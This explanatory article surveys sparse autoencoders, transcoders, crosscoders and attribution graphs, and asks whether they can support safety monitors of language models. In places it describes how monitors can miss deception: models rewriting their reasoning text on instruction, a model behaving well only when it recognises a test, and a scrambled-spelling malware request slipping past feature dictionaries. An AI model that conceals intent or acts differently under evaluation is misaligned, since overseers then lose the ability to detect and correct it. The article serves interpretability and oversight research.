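# Crosscoders, Transcoders and Attribution Graphs: Can They Support Safety Monitoring Where Single-Layer Feature Maps Fall Short?

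## What a single-layer feature map shows and what it leaves out

Transcoders, crosscoders and attribution graphs are methods for studying how a large language model turns input text into output. They come from mechanistic interpretability, the effort to describe a trained network's computations in terms people can understand. All three build on an older tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which lists the concepts active at one place in a model. These tools interest developers and government testers because a model's internal activity may show signs of deception or harmful intent that its written output does not. A map of a single layer picks up some of these signs but misses others.

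### The residual stream, attention and MLP layers

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces new tokens one at a time. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 96 layers.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each token position the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself. Every layer reads from it and adds its result to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have written. What one layer writes stays available to all later ones unless a layer in between cancels it.

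Attention layers and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers both read from the stream and write to it. Attention moves information between token positions. In "Maria lost her keys, so she called a locksmith", for example, it can carry information about Maria to the position of "she". Each attention layer has many heads working in parallel. A head compares the current token with earlier ones to determine which positions to copy from, and uses a separate set of weights to determine what to copy. The MLP layer then processes each position on its own. It passes the vector through a large bank of neurons, which are simple units with a nonlinear response, and writes the result back to the stream.

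### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

A typical neuron in a language model seems to respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes the model hard to interpret. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons or dimensions. It represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations (the numbers a model computes as it runs) rather than as a single neuron, and these directions overlap slightly.

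Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in a network small enough to inspect completely. They trained it to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was active only rarely, the network stored additional ones in overlapping directions. Overlap makes one feature's activity look like faint activity in its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active at the same time, and a nonlinear step at the output filters out small amounts of noise. A purely linear version of the network never stored more features than it had dimensions.

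Superposition is useful in large models because far more neurons write to the residual stream than it has dimensions. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons have written to the stream for each of its dimensions.

An SAE tries to undo the overlap. It is a small separate network that researchers train on the activations at one place in a model. Its encoder turns an activation vector **x** into a much longer list of feature activations, most of them zero. Its decoder holds one direction **W**ᵢ for each feature and rebuilds the vector by adding up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its activation *f*ᵢ. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained theirs to minimise this loss, averaged over many tokens:

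$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{W}_i \rVert$$

The first term is the squared distance between the true vector **x** and its reconstruction **x̂**. The second penalizes every active feature, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without multiplying by the length of **W**ᵢ, training could shrink the activations and lengthen the directions to match, which would lower the penalty and change nothing else.

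Templeton and colleagues applied the method to the middle layer of the residual stream in Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from Anthropic. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million features, 65% of which never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. People could tell what many of the features meant from the texts that activated them. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, though the dictionary's training data had no pictures. Others responded to security flaws in code, flattery, lying and power-seeking.

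One small test suggests how such a map could help with safety. Templeton and colleagues asked the model to forget a word, which a transformer cannot do, and the model said it had. Just before the reply, a feature for inner conflicts and dilemmas was active. When the researchers set that feature to twice its normal maximum, the model gave the word and explained that it could not forget. This was a single prompt, and the feature also fires on fictional characters facing a dilemma, so it is far from being a lie detector. The researchers also warned against reading much into the existence of such features, since a model can represent the idea of lying without lying.

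### What a safety monitor is for

In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, divides oversight into audits before release, monitoring during use and investigation after an incident. Monitoring during use requires a monitor, a system that watches a model at work and triggers a safeguard or a human review when something looks wrong. The monitor is usually a second AI model. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it reviews the first model's actions and the reasoning text the first model writes while planning them.

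That arrangement depends on the text, which has become a less reliable guide. OpenAI tested whether its GPT-6 Astra model could alter its written reasoning on instruction. Financial Express reported in *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* that, when the reasoning ran to roughly a thousand tokens, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also needs less written reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that, without writing out any working, Astra solved mathematics problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for previously tested models was problems that take about six minutes.

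More text does not always help the monitor. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (in the Brazilian magazine Exame, 2026) describes a simulated security exercise in which one OpenAI model checked another's records for violations. The checker missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full written reasoning. OpenAI did not disclose how many records it had compared. In other researchers' experiments, though, reading the reasoning revealed problems that were not visible from the actions alone.

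A monitor that reads activations would look for deception, harmful intent and awareness of being tested, all of which a model's text can conceal. Test awareness has already made one safety evaluation unreliable. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, recounts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's standard alignment tests. The rate rose to about 8% when researchers subtracted from the activations a direction associated with recognising a test.

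### The coverage gap and its six parts

The coverage gap is the safety-relevant activity in a model that a monitor built on a feature map misses. For a single-layer SAE, this gap has six parts, each with a different cause.

The most obvious gap is *unmapped layers*. A dictionary at the middle layer has no access to anything computed in later layers. It misses less from earlier layers, because the residual stream still carries most of what they wrote. Anthropic's team ran into this problem with Claude 3 Sonnet. On some prompts, the influential features reflected only the raw input or the model's next word, and the researchers suspected that the interesting computation happened before or after the layer they had mapped. They also judged that finding every feature in every layer this way would take much more computing power than training the model had.

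A single-layer feature map also leaves out *computation between layers*. Claude 3 Sonnet correctly completes the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" with "Sacramento". When Anthropic's researchers switched off the active middle-layer features one by one, the five that mattered most stood for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. This list does not show which features led to which. The California feature also ranked only 97th by activation strength on the prompt, so a monitor that looked only at the strongest features would have missed it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) argues that SAEs decompose representations, but explaining how a model reaches an answer requires decomposing computations.

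A single-layer feature map also leaves out how attention selects tokens. It can show the information that a head has copied to a token, but the dictionary doesn't capture the comparison that made the head attend to one earlier token rather than another. This could matter a good deal for an agent that reads web pages and emails, since an attack may depend on which line of a long document the model attends to.

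The fourth part is *reconstruction error*, the share of the activations that the dictionary fails to rebuild. The features a dictionary does recover may be accurate and still omit what a monitor needs to find. In the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, the missing share was as much as 35% of the variance. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its size. A monitor might therefore be able to estimate how much is missing on a given token, but not what is missing. The other half of the error contains fewer unlearned features, which suggests that a bigger dictionary would not remove all of it. Reconstruction is worst on unusual inputs, including those people write to get round a model's safeguards. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for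 malware in scrambled spelling, almost all of what their dictionary had to account for on the scrambled words fell into the error, even though that dictionary covered every layer.

*Suppressed features* are harder to notice because they are inactive. Ameisen and colleagues describe features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that represent being unable to answer. Features for familiar names, such as Michael Jordan, suppress them. If this happens when the model does not know the answer, it may invent one. A list of active features would omit the suppressed feature that caused the error, which is one of millions that are inactive on any prompt.

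The last thing a feature map leaves out is *unexamined traffic*, the prompts that nobody studies. Examining a sample of prompts reveals nothing directly about the rest. Always-on monitoring, which computes a signal on every token a model processes, is possible with an SAE, but someone has to decide in advance which of its millions of features should raise an alarm. Studying prompts one at a time covers far less traffic. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other groups, counted a little over 7,000 attribution graphs on Neuronpedia, the public site where anyone can generate them. Each graph covers a single prompt, and a popular chatbot receives vastly more than 7,000 prompts a day.

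### The linear probe as the method to beat

Researchers can also read activations with a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects one chosen property. To build one, a researcher collects examples with and without the property, such as honest and dishonest answers, records the model's activations on both, and fits a single direction that separates them. Scoring a token then takes only one dot product between that direction and the token's activation vector. Researchers have used probes to find representations of honesty, harmlessness and positions in board games.

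Lindsey and colleagues call probes a supervised method and SAEs an unsupervised one. A probe tests a hypothesis somebody already holds, while an SAE can find concepts nobody thought to look for, as it did with the inner-conflict feature. That is the main argument for using SAEs even though they take more resources. It applies more to discovery than to alarms, because once a safety team knows it wants to catch deception, it can collect examples and train a probe.

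The probe also avoids two parts of the coverage gap, because it can use information in the raw activations that a dictionary fails to reconstruct, and it needs little enough compute to run on all traffic. Like the SAE, it covers one layer at a time and does not show how the model arrived at the state it detects. Its particular weakness is its dependence on the training set, so a probe trained on crude lies may miss subtle ones. Google DeepMind's team found that classifiers built on sparse features mostly did no better on unfamiliar cases, although researchers had expected them to. To be worth adding to a monitor, a cross-layer method must therefore catch something that a well-made probe misses, or lead researchers to a danger for which nobody had built a probe, rather than just improve on a single-layer SAE.

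### The hope behind cross-layer methods

The case for going beyond one layer is that a model produces a harmful output through computation across several layers. A transcoder approximates the computation of an MLP layer, whereas an SAE describes only a state. A crosscoder uses one shared set of features for several layers, so a concept keeps the same label across them. An attribution graph links the features active on one prompt into chains from the words of the prompt to those of the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, see this as a path towards audits for deception and covert goals. In such an audit, an analyst would trace a suspicious reply back layer by layer to find where the computation shifted from answering the question to hiding the answer, even without knowing beforehand what to look for.

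## How transcoders and crosscoders follow features across layers

Tracing an answer back through a model requires measuring how strongly each feature affects later ones. An MLP layer with thousands of nonlinear neurons sits between one layer's features and the next, and a sparse autoencoder doesn't explain what happens inside it. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the MLP layer. Crosscoders address a different problem. One concept can be present in many layers, and separate dictionaries give it a separate feature in each.

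### What an SAE leaves unexplained at an MLP layer

Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on the input of an MLP layer and another on its output, and wants to know which input features cause a given output feature. An SAE feature usually mixes a great many neurons, and each neuron responds nonlinearly, so the effect of one feature depends on what else is active. The researcher can estimate the effect on a single prompt by changing the input feature and watching the output, or by computing a gradient (the rate at which one changes with the other). However, that estimate may not hold for other prompts.

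*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses surnames to illustrate the limits of studying a single prompt. An experiment on one prompt might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature, but it would not show whether English surnames have the same effect, or whether the later feature sometimes stays inactive when a Polish surname appears. A safety monitor needs general answers because nobody has studied most of the prompts it processes.

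### The transcoder

A transcoder has an encoder and a decoder, like an SAE, but a different target. It takes in the vector **x** that enters an MLP layer and predicts the vector that comes out:

$$\mathbf{z}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \mathrm{TC}(\mathbf{x})=W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone. Each entry *z*ᵢ is the activation of one feature. The feature's encoder vector **e**ᵢ (a row of the encoder matrix) determines which inputs activate it, and its decoder vector **d**ᵢ (a column of the decoder matrix) is what it adds to the output. Dunefsky and colleagues trained their transcoders to minimise

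$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x})-\mathrm{TC}(\mathbf{x})\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert_1$$

As in the SAE loss, the first term measures the error and the second penalises active features. The trained transcoder is also an MLP layer, much wider than the original but with few units active at a time.

Once transcoders have replaced the MLP layers, the direct link between two features becomes simple. Feature *i* adds *z*ᵢ**d**ᵢ to the residual stream. A later feature *j* takes the dot product of the stream with its own encoder vector. At the same token position, the contribution of *i* to the input of *j* is therefore

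$$z_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{e}_j)$$

Transformers also rescale the stream before each layer, and circuit-tracing methods usually hold that scale fixed. The part in brackets depends only on the weights, so it is the same on every prompt. If it equals 0.5 and feature *i* has an activation of 4, then *i* adds 2 to the input of *j*. If it is zero, *i* never acts directly on *j*. A similar formula covers information that an attention head copies from another token, but it treats the head's attention pattern as fixed.

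Dunefsky and colleagues tested how much these weights reveal by trying to work out what a feature meant before reading any text that activated it. In one trial with the 12-layer GPT-2 Small, they traced a feature back to earlier ones for semicolons, years, an opening bracket and surnames. They guessed that it responded to semicolons in academic citations, and the texts that activated it most confirmed this. The result is impressive, though the model was small and the feature simple. The weights are noisier at a larger scale. In an 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest positive weights joined features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. A large weight between a "deception" feature and a "refusal" feature would therefore be weak evidence that the model ever uses the connection.

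Transcoder features do not seem harder to understand than SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues rated 50 random features of each kind without knowing which was which, and judged 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the SAE's interpretable. Transcoders also matched or beat SAEs at preserving the model's predictions for a given number of active features, although the researchers had tuned the learning rate only on transcoders. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a controlled comparison in which the transcoder scored better on every metric at every sparsity setting. This is surprising because the transcoder has the harder task of predicting a vector from a different one, while the SAE is given the vector it has to rebuild.

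### Skip transcoders and features that are really neurons

A small set of active features is a poor way to reproduce the part of an MLP layer's work that is close to linear, because each feature can contribute only one direction. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, gave that part a route of its own. Their skip transcoder adds a plain linear map from input to output:

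$$f(\mathbf{x})=W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_1)+W_{\text{skip}}\,\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_2$$

TopK keeps the *k* largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so training needs no sparsity penalty. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, a skip transcoder with 32 active features raised prediction loss by 0.73% when it replaced an MLP layer, compared with 1.23% for a plain transcoder and 1.10% for an SAE. Paulo and colleagues also had a language model describe each feature, then measured how well a language model could use the description to pick out texts that activate the feature. Accuracy was 80.9% for the skip transcoder, 78.7% for the plain one and 70.2% for the SAE.

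The drawback is that whatever passes through the linear map has no feature attached. Paulo and colleagues expected this not to obstruct circuit tracing, but they left the contents of the map for others to study. A monitor that uses only the features would miss anything relevant that passes through the map.

Some transcoder features may also reveal less than they seem to, because they closely match single neurons already in the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, searched 13 openly available transcoders for features whose encoder and decoder vectors both line up with a single neuron of the original MLP layer. These "neuron features" make up a minority of each dictionary but a large share of the activity in late layers, and more than half of it in Google's Gemma 3 models. When they trained a transcoder twice from different random starting points,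 most of the features that appeared both times were neuron features. Other features varied more between runs, so an alarm tied to one of them might have no matching feature after retraining.

Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common two-word phrases and, for each one, looked for a transcoder feature or a neuron that activated most strongly on that phrase. They found a suitable transcoder feature for 75.6% of the phrases and a suitable neuron for almost none. The case for using a transcoder is therefore strongest when a monitor has to detect something narrow and specific.

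### The cross-layer transcoder

To cover a whole model, researchers can train a separate transcoder for every layer. These per-layer transcoders (PLTs) tend to contain the same concept many times. Ameisen and colleagues attribute this to the residual stream, which in many models grows exponentially in size from layer to layer. Because each layer receives a rescaled version of the stream, old information fades unless later layers write it again. A concept used across many layers therefore gets a new feature in each layer that amplifies it. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from PLTs contained a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. If one layer's dictionary lacks the feature for its step in such a path, an analyst cannot trace the path any further back.

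A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lets one feature do the work of the whole chain. Its features read the residual stream at one layer, as a PLT's do:

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\right)$$

JumpReLU passes a value on unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The difference lies in the decoder. The CLT predicts the MLP output at layer ℓ from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

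$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for a ten-layer model, a feature in layer 3 has eight decoder vectors, one for each layer from 3 to 10. The feature can write something different to each layer, but it has only one activation per token. CLTs take a lot of compute to train because they have so many decoder vectors.

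Training minimises the sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}}=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\lVert\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}-\mathbf{y}^{\ell}\rVert^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity}}=\lambda\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tanh\left(c\,\lVert\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\,a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

The first term is the squared error over all layers. In the second term, *N* is the number of features per layer, and the norm is the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. The tanh function rises from zero and levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature is penalized hardly more than a moderately active one, and the penalty is close to a count of active features. The transcoder penalty above keeps growing with activation, which tends to make activations smaller than they should be.

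### A worked example: three features become one

In a made-up model, a single number in the residual stream represents "Copenhagen". The word sets this number to 1. Each of the first three MLP layers reads the current number and adds a copy of it, so the number goes from 1 to 2, then 4, then 8. Both kinds of transcoder can reproduce the three MLP outputs exactly.

| Layer | Number in the stream | MLP output | PLT: activation × decoder | CLT: activation × decoder |
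|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 × 1 | 1 × 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 × 1 | 1 × 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 × 1 | 1 × 4 |

The per-layer transcoders (PLTs) need three features that mean "Copenhagen", one for each layer, while the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) needs only one. That feature reads the residual stream at layer 1, activates at 1, and writes 1, 2 and 4 to the three layers, using a separate decoder vector for each.

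The sparsity penalty is lower for the single feature. With λ and *c* both set to 1, the three separate features would have a total penalty of tanh(1) + tanh(2) + tanh(4), or about 2.72. The joined decoder vectors of the CLT feature have length √(1² + 2² + 4²), or about 4.6, so its penalty would be tanh(4.6), or about 1.00. Reconstruction is perfect either way, so training would produce the merged version.

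Now suppose that a "Denmark" feature in layer 4 reads the final value of 8. In the CLT, 1 comes directly from the word and 7 from the Copenhagen feature. With PLTs, the same 7 comes from three features, which contribute 1, 2 and 4. These features also act on one another, so the analyst has to separate their effects.

Because of this simplification, the CLT matches the original model on the undisturbed prompt but responds differently to interventions. If an experimenter blocks the output of the first MLP layer in the original model, the second layer still reads the 1 that the word supplied, and the stream recovers to 4. Switching off the CLT's only Copenhagen feature removes all three contributions and leaves 1. Adding the feature to the original model, by contrast, has a larger effect than the CLT predicts. If the experimenter writes 1, 2 and 4 into the stream of a prompt that does not mention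 Copenhagen, the model's own MLP layers amplify the early additions and the total reaches 12 instead of 7. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this double counting by fixing the MLP outputs at precomputed values up to a chosen layer.

Their real Copenhagen prompt raised a similar concern. The CLT reduced the seven features to features in layer 1. The PLT graph also contained a loop in which Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature and the two then reinforced each other over several layers, but the CLT did not show this loop. If the original model works that way, the CLT's shorter explanation is wrong about the mechanism.

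### What the extra decoders buy

The clearest benefit is shorter explanations. In one example from the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues used a single prompt that posed an analogy about capital cities. The average path from an input word to the output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with PLTs, when both had ten million features. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) give the same reason for using CLTs, because duplicated features help expand graphs to hundreds of nodes, too many to analyse comfortably. They released software for training CLTs and used it on Llama 3.2 1B, with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, so the method no longer depends on Anthropic's private code.

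A CLT does not always imitate the model better than PLTs do. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) treats PLTs as CLTs without the decoders that lead to later layers. In an image model, the two performed very similarly when they replaced MLP layers, and both did poorly when they replaced every MLP layer for every part of the image. Unlike the PLTs, the CLT gave an explicit record of how much each early feature contributed to each later layer.

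The way a CLT chooses its active features matters too. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer open model, aiming for 360 active features per token. Their JumpReLU version settled at 452 and left 32.2% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. About 41% of its features had stopped firing. Their new method ranks the features of all layers together, by activation times decoder length, and keeps the top 360. It left 27.1% of the variance unexplained, and 3.2% of its features had stopped firing. Most of the improvement in explained variance came from fixing the number of active features, because a version that kept exactly ten per layer left 27.6% unexplained. The JumpReLU version also used a different sparsity penalty from Anthropic's, so the comparison is weak evidence about Anthropic's own CLTs.

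Most of layers 10 to 22, where the outputs are hardest to predict, received 12 to 14 active features each, and the last layer received fewer than one on average. Layer 3 received nearly 14, although its output is easy to predict. Zhuo and colleagues say this happens because an early feature can write to every later layer with little additional downside. Training therefore favors CLTs that explain late layers through early features, whether or not the original model works that way. In a preliminary check on two open CLTs, Shabalin and Piotrowski found signs that these cross-layer links do not match the model's own computation.

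### The crosscoder

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced a more general kind of shared dictionary in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. They had two reasons to expect features to span several layers.

The same feature can persist across several layers. Suppose features 1 and 2 are present in five consecutive layers, and the model combines them into feature 3, which is present in the last three. Separate SAEs for each layer would list 13 features, with five copies each of the first two and three of the third. Most of the links between them would only show that a feature was still present. An ideal crosscoder would list each feature once, for a total of three.

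The other reason was that the model might spread one concept's computation over several layers. Two neighbouring MLP layers share the residual stream, so they can behave almost like two halves of one larger layer. A single-layer dictionary would then capture only part of the concept.

The basic crosscoder computes one set of feature activations from all the layers together and uses it to rebuild each of them:

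$$\mathbf{f}=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_{\ell}W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\right),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{a}}^{\ell}=W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}$$

Here **a**^ℓ stands for the model's activations at layer ℓ, not for feature activations as in the CLT formulas. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{\ell}\lVert\mathbf{a}^{\ell}-\hat{\mathbf{a}}^{\ell}\rVert^2+\sum_i f_i\sum_{\ell}\lVert\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert$$

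The penalty multiplies each feature's activation by the sum of its decoder vectors' lengths across the layers. For a feature with a decoder vector of length 1 in each of four layers, the penalty is 4 per unit of activation. If the penalty used the length of the four vectors concatenated into one, as the CLT penalty does, it would be only 2, which would favor features that spread over layers. Lindsey and colleagues chose the sum because it lets layer-specific features show up and makes the loss comparable with that of separate SAEs.

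Researchers reported preliminary results comparing one crosscoder for all layers of an 18-layer model with 18 separate SAEs. For the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a clearly lower loss. At large compute budgets, it needed roughly twice as much computation to reach the same loss, but it described the whole model's activity with far fewer active features.

Most of the crosscoder's features were strongest in one layer and faded gradually on either side. A feature could fire on the same tokens throughout the model while its decoder vector pointed in a different direction in each layer, although these directions were more similar than chance would predict. A linear probe direction that detects a property in one layer may therefore be wrong for another. A crosscoder provides a matching direction for each layer it covers.

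### How CLTs and crosscoders are related

A CLT is a type of crosscoder. Lindsey and colleagues treat SAEs and transcoders as special cases of the same family, which differ in the activations a feature is computed from and the activations it helps reconstruct.

| Dictionary | A feature reads | A feature helps to rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | activations at one place | the same activations |
| Transcoder or PLT | the MLP input at one layer | the MLP output at that layer |
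| Acausal crosscoder | all covered layers | all covered layers |
| Weakly causal crosscoder | one layer | that layer and all later ones |
| CLT (strictly causal crosscoder) | the residual stream at one layer | the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones |

"Crosscoder" usually means the acausal type, in which features read late layers as well as early ones. It can show that a concept persists across layers, but not which features cause which. A CLT can, because each of its features reads only one layer and never writes to earlier ones. In the 18-layer model, however, this kind of restriction meant that the weakly causal version needed three to four times as many features as the acausal one to perform equally well.

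The same approach can separate the features an MLP layer receives from those it creates. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder that read only the residual stream before an MLP layer but reconstructed both that stream and the layer's output. Its features fell into three distinct groups: those found mainly before the layer, those found mainly after it, and those found in both places. One feature found mainly after the layer responded to words for uniqueness in general, and its strongest inputs were features for particular words such as "special" and "exceptional". Researchers can also train a crosscoder on two models at once to look for differences between them.

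### How many layers really drive a crosscoder feature?

Researchers have usually judged whether a crosscoder feature spans several layers by the lengths of its decoder vectors. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, found that this can be misleading. They trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four small open models and compared two measures. *Norm coherence* uses the decoder length *N* of feature *i* at each layer:

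$$c_i^{\,n}=\frac{\sum_{\ell}N_{i,\ell}}{\max_{\ell}N_{i,\ell}}$$

It equals 1 if all the weight is in one layer and 8 if all eight layers have equal weight. *Functional coherence* has the same form but replaces the decoder length with the relative change in the feature's activation, averaged over many tokens, when one layer's activations are set to zero at the crosscoder's input. If zeroing one layer changes a feature's activation by 90% and zeroing any of the other seven changes it by 10%, its functional coherence is (0.9 + 7 × 0.1) / 0.9, or about 1.8.

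In Pythia-410M, the average norm coherence, which reflects how many layers a feature writes to, was above 7. The average functional coherence, which reflects how many layers a feature reads from, was about 2. The typical feature wrote to all eight layers but depended on only one or two. This gap alone is not necessarily a flaw, because CLT features read one layer and write to many by design, and a persistent concept can be detectable from a single layer.

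The stronger evidence of a problem comes from what the features detected. The researchers tested the best single feature for each of six tasks, such as recognising a text's topic, language or sentiment. On Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B, the standard crosscoder's average score was well below that of ordinary SAEs. In an improved crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, the features with the highest functional coherence responded to meanings, such as US states and cities or verbs of advocacy. Those with the lowest responded to digits, closing brackets and fragments of words.

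Demou and colleagues trace the weakness to the standard design, in which each layer has its own independent weights and nothing in the loss rewards a feature for using several layers. Their improved version, the fmxcoder, makes two changes. First, it builds the weights for all layers from shared parts. Each weight belongs to a position *j* in the activation vector, a feature *i* and a layer ℓ, and the fmxcoder computes it from three small matrices:

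$$E_{j,i,\ell}=\mathrm{Tr}\left(G^{(1)}_{j}\,G^{(2)}_{i}\,G^{(3)}_{\ell}\right)$$

Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Every feature uses the same matrix for a given layer, so an adjustment to one layer affects the others through the shared parts. The second change is masking. During training, each layer's input has a 5% chance of being set to zero, and the crosscoder must still rebuild that layer. A feature that relies on a single layer fails whenever that layer is missing.

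The table gives the average F1 score over the six tasks, using the best single feature for each. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of true cases found, and 100 is perfect.

| Model | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | fmxcoder, no masking | fmxcoder, 5% masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
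| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The fmxcoder beat both alternatives on every model, and its reconstruction error was 25–50% lower than the standard crosscoder's. On Gemma 2 2B, however, separate SAEs reconstructed the activations more accurately. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, also classed more of the fmxcoder's features as meaningful concepts (3,319 of 16,384 on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 405 for the standard crosscoder). The researchers consider this judge unreliable at telling a shared meaning from a shared grammatical role.

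The best F1 scores came without masking, but functional coherence stayed at about 2. Masking roughly doubled functional coherence but lowered F1 by five to nine points. Features that draw on more layers were therefore not better detectors, at least on these tasks, and the gain in detection came from the shared weights. Each result comes from one training run, and none of the six tasks involves deception or harmful intent.

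Anyone building a safety monitor should test which layers an alarm depends on before assuming it reflects the whole model. The test takes only one extra pass through the crosscoder for each layer the crosscoder covers. An alarm that depends on a single layer may still work, but a linear probe on that layer would take less compute, so it makes sense to try the probe first.

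## How an attribution graph is built for one prompt

An attribution graph shows how a model arrived at one output token on one prompt. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the transcoder features active on them, the transcoder's errors and the output token. Its edges give the direct effect of each node on later ones. Ameisen and colleagues developed the procedure for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). It also works with per-layer transcoders, which *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used to look for forward planning in the Qwen-3 family of open models.

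### A copy of the model for one prompt

The researcher first runs the prompt through the original model and records each MLP layer's input and output, the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators (the numbers that set the scale of the residual stream before each layer). The researcher then feeds the recorded MLP inputs to the CLT to find the active features, roughly a hundred at each token position.

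The simplest way to use these features is to replace the model's MLP layers with the CLT, which gives the *replacement model*. Its attention layers work as usual, but the CLT's error in one layer changes the input to the next, and the errors compound. The replacement model often predicts a different token, and explaining that token would be little help in understanding the original model.

Ameisen and colleagues build a *local replacement model* that is valid for a single prompt. They freeze the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at the values recorded on that prompt. An attention head normally computes its pattern from the residual stream through a nonlinear function. With the pattern frozen, the head copies a fixed share of the information at one position to another, which is a linear operation. The graph can therefore show what a head copied, but not why it attended to the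 token it copied from.

The method also corrects the CLT's errors. At each layer and token position, it subtracts the CLT's reconstruction from the true MLP output and adds the difference back as a constant. Each constant becomes an *error node*, which has edges to later nodes but none coming in, so an analyst cannot trace a path back past it.

The local replacement model exactly matches the original model's activations and output on the prompt it was built for. The construction guarantees this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way, and their outputs can differ greatly on other prompts.

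### Why the edges into a feature add up

The edge from a source feature *s* to a target *t* is the source's activation times a linear weight:

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},\qquad w_{s\to t}=\sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1}\mathbf{d}_s^{\,\ell}\cdot\left(J_{\ell}\,\mathbf{e}_t\right)$$

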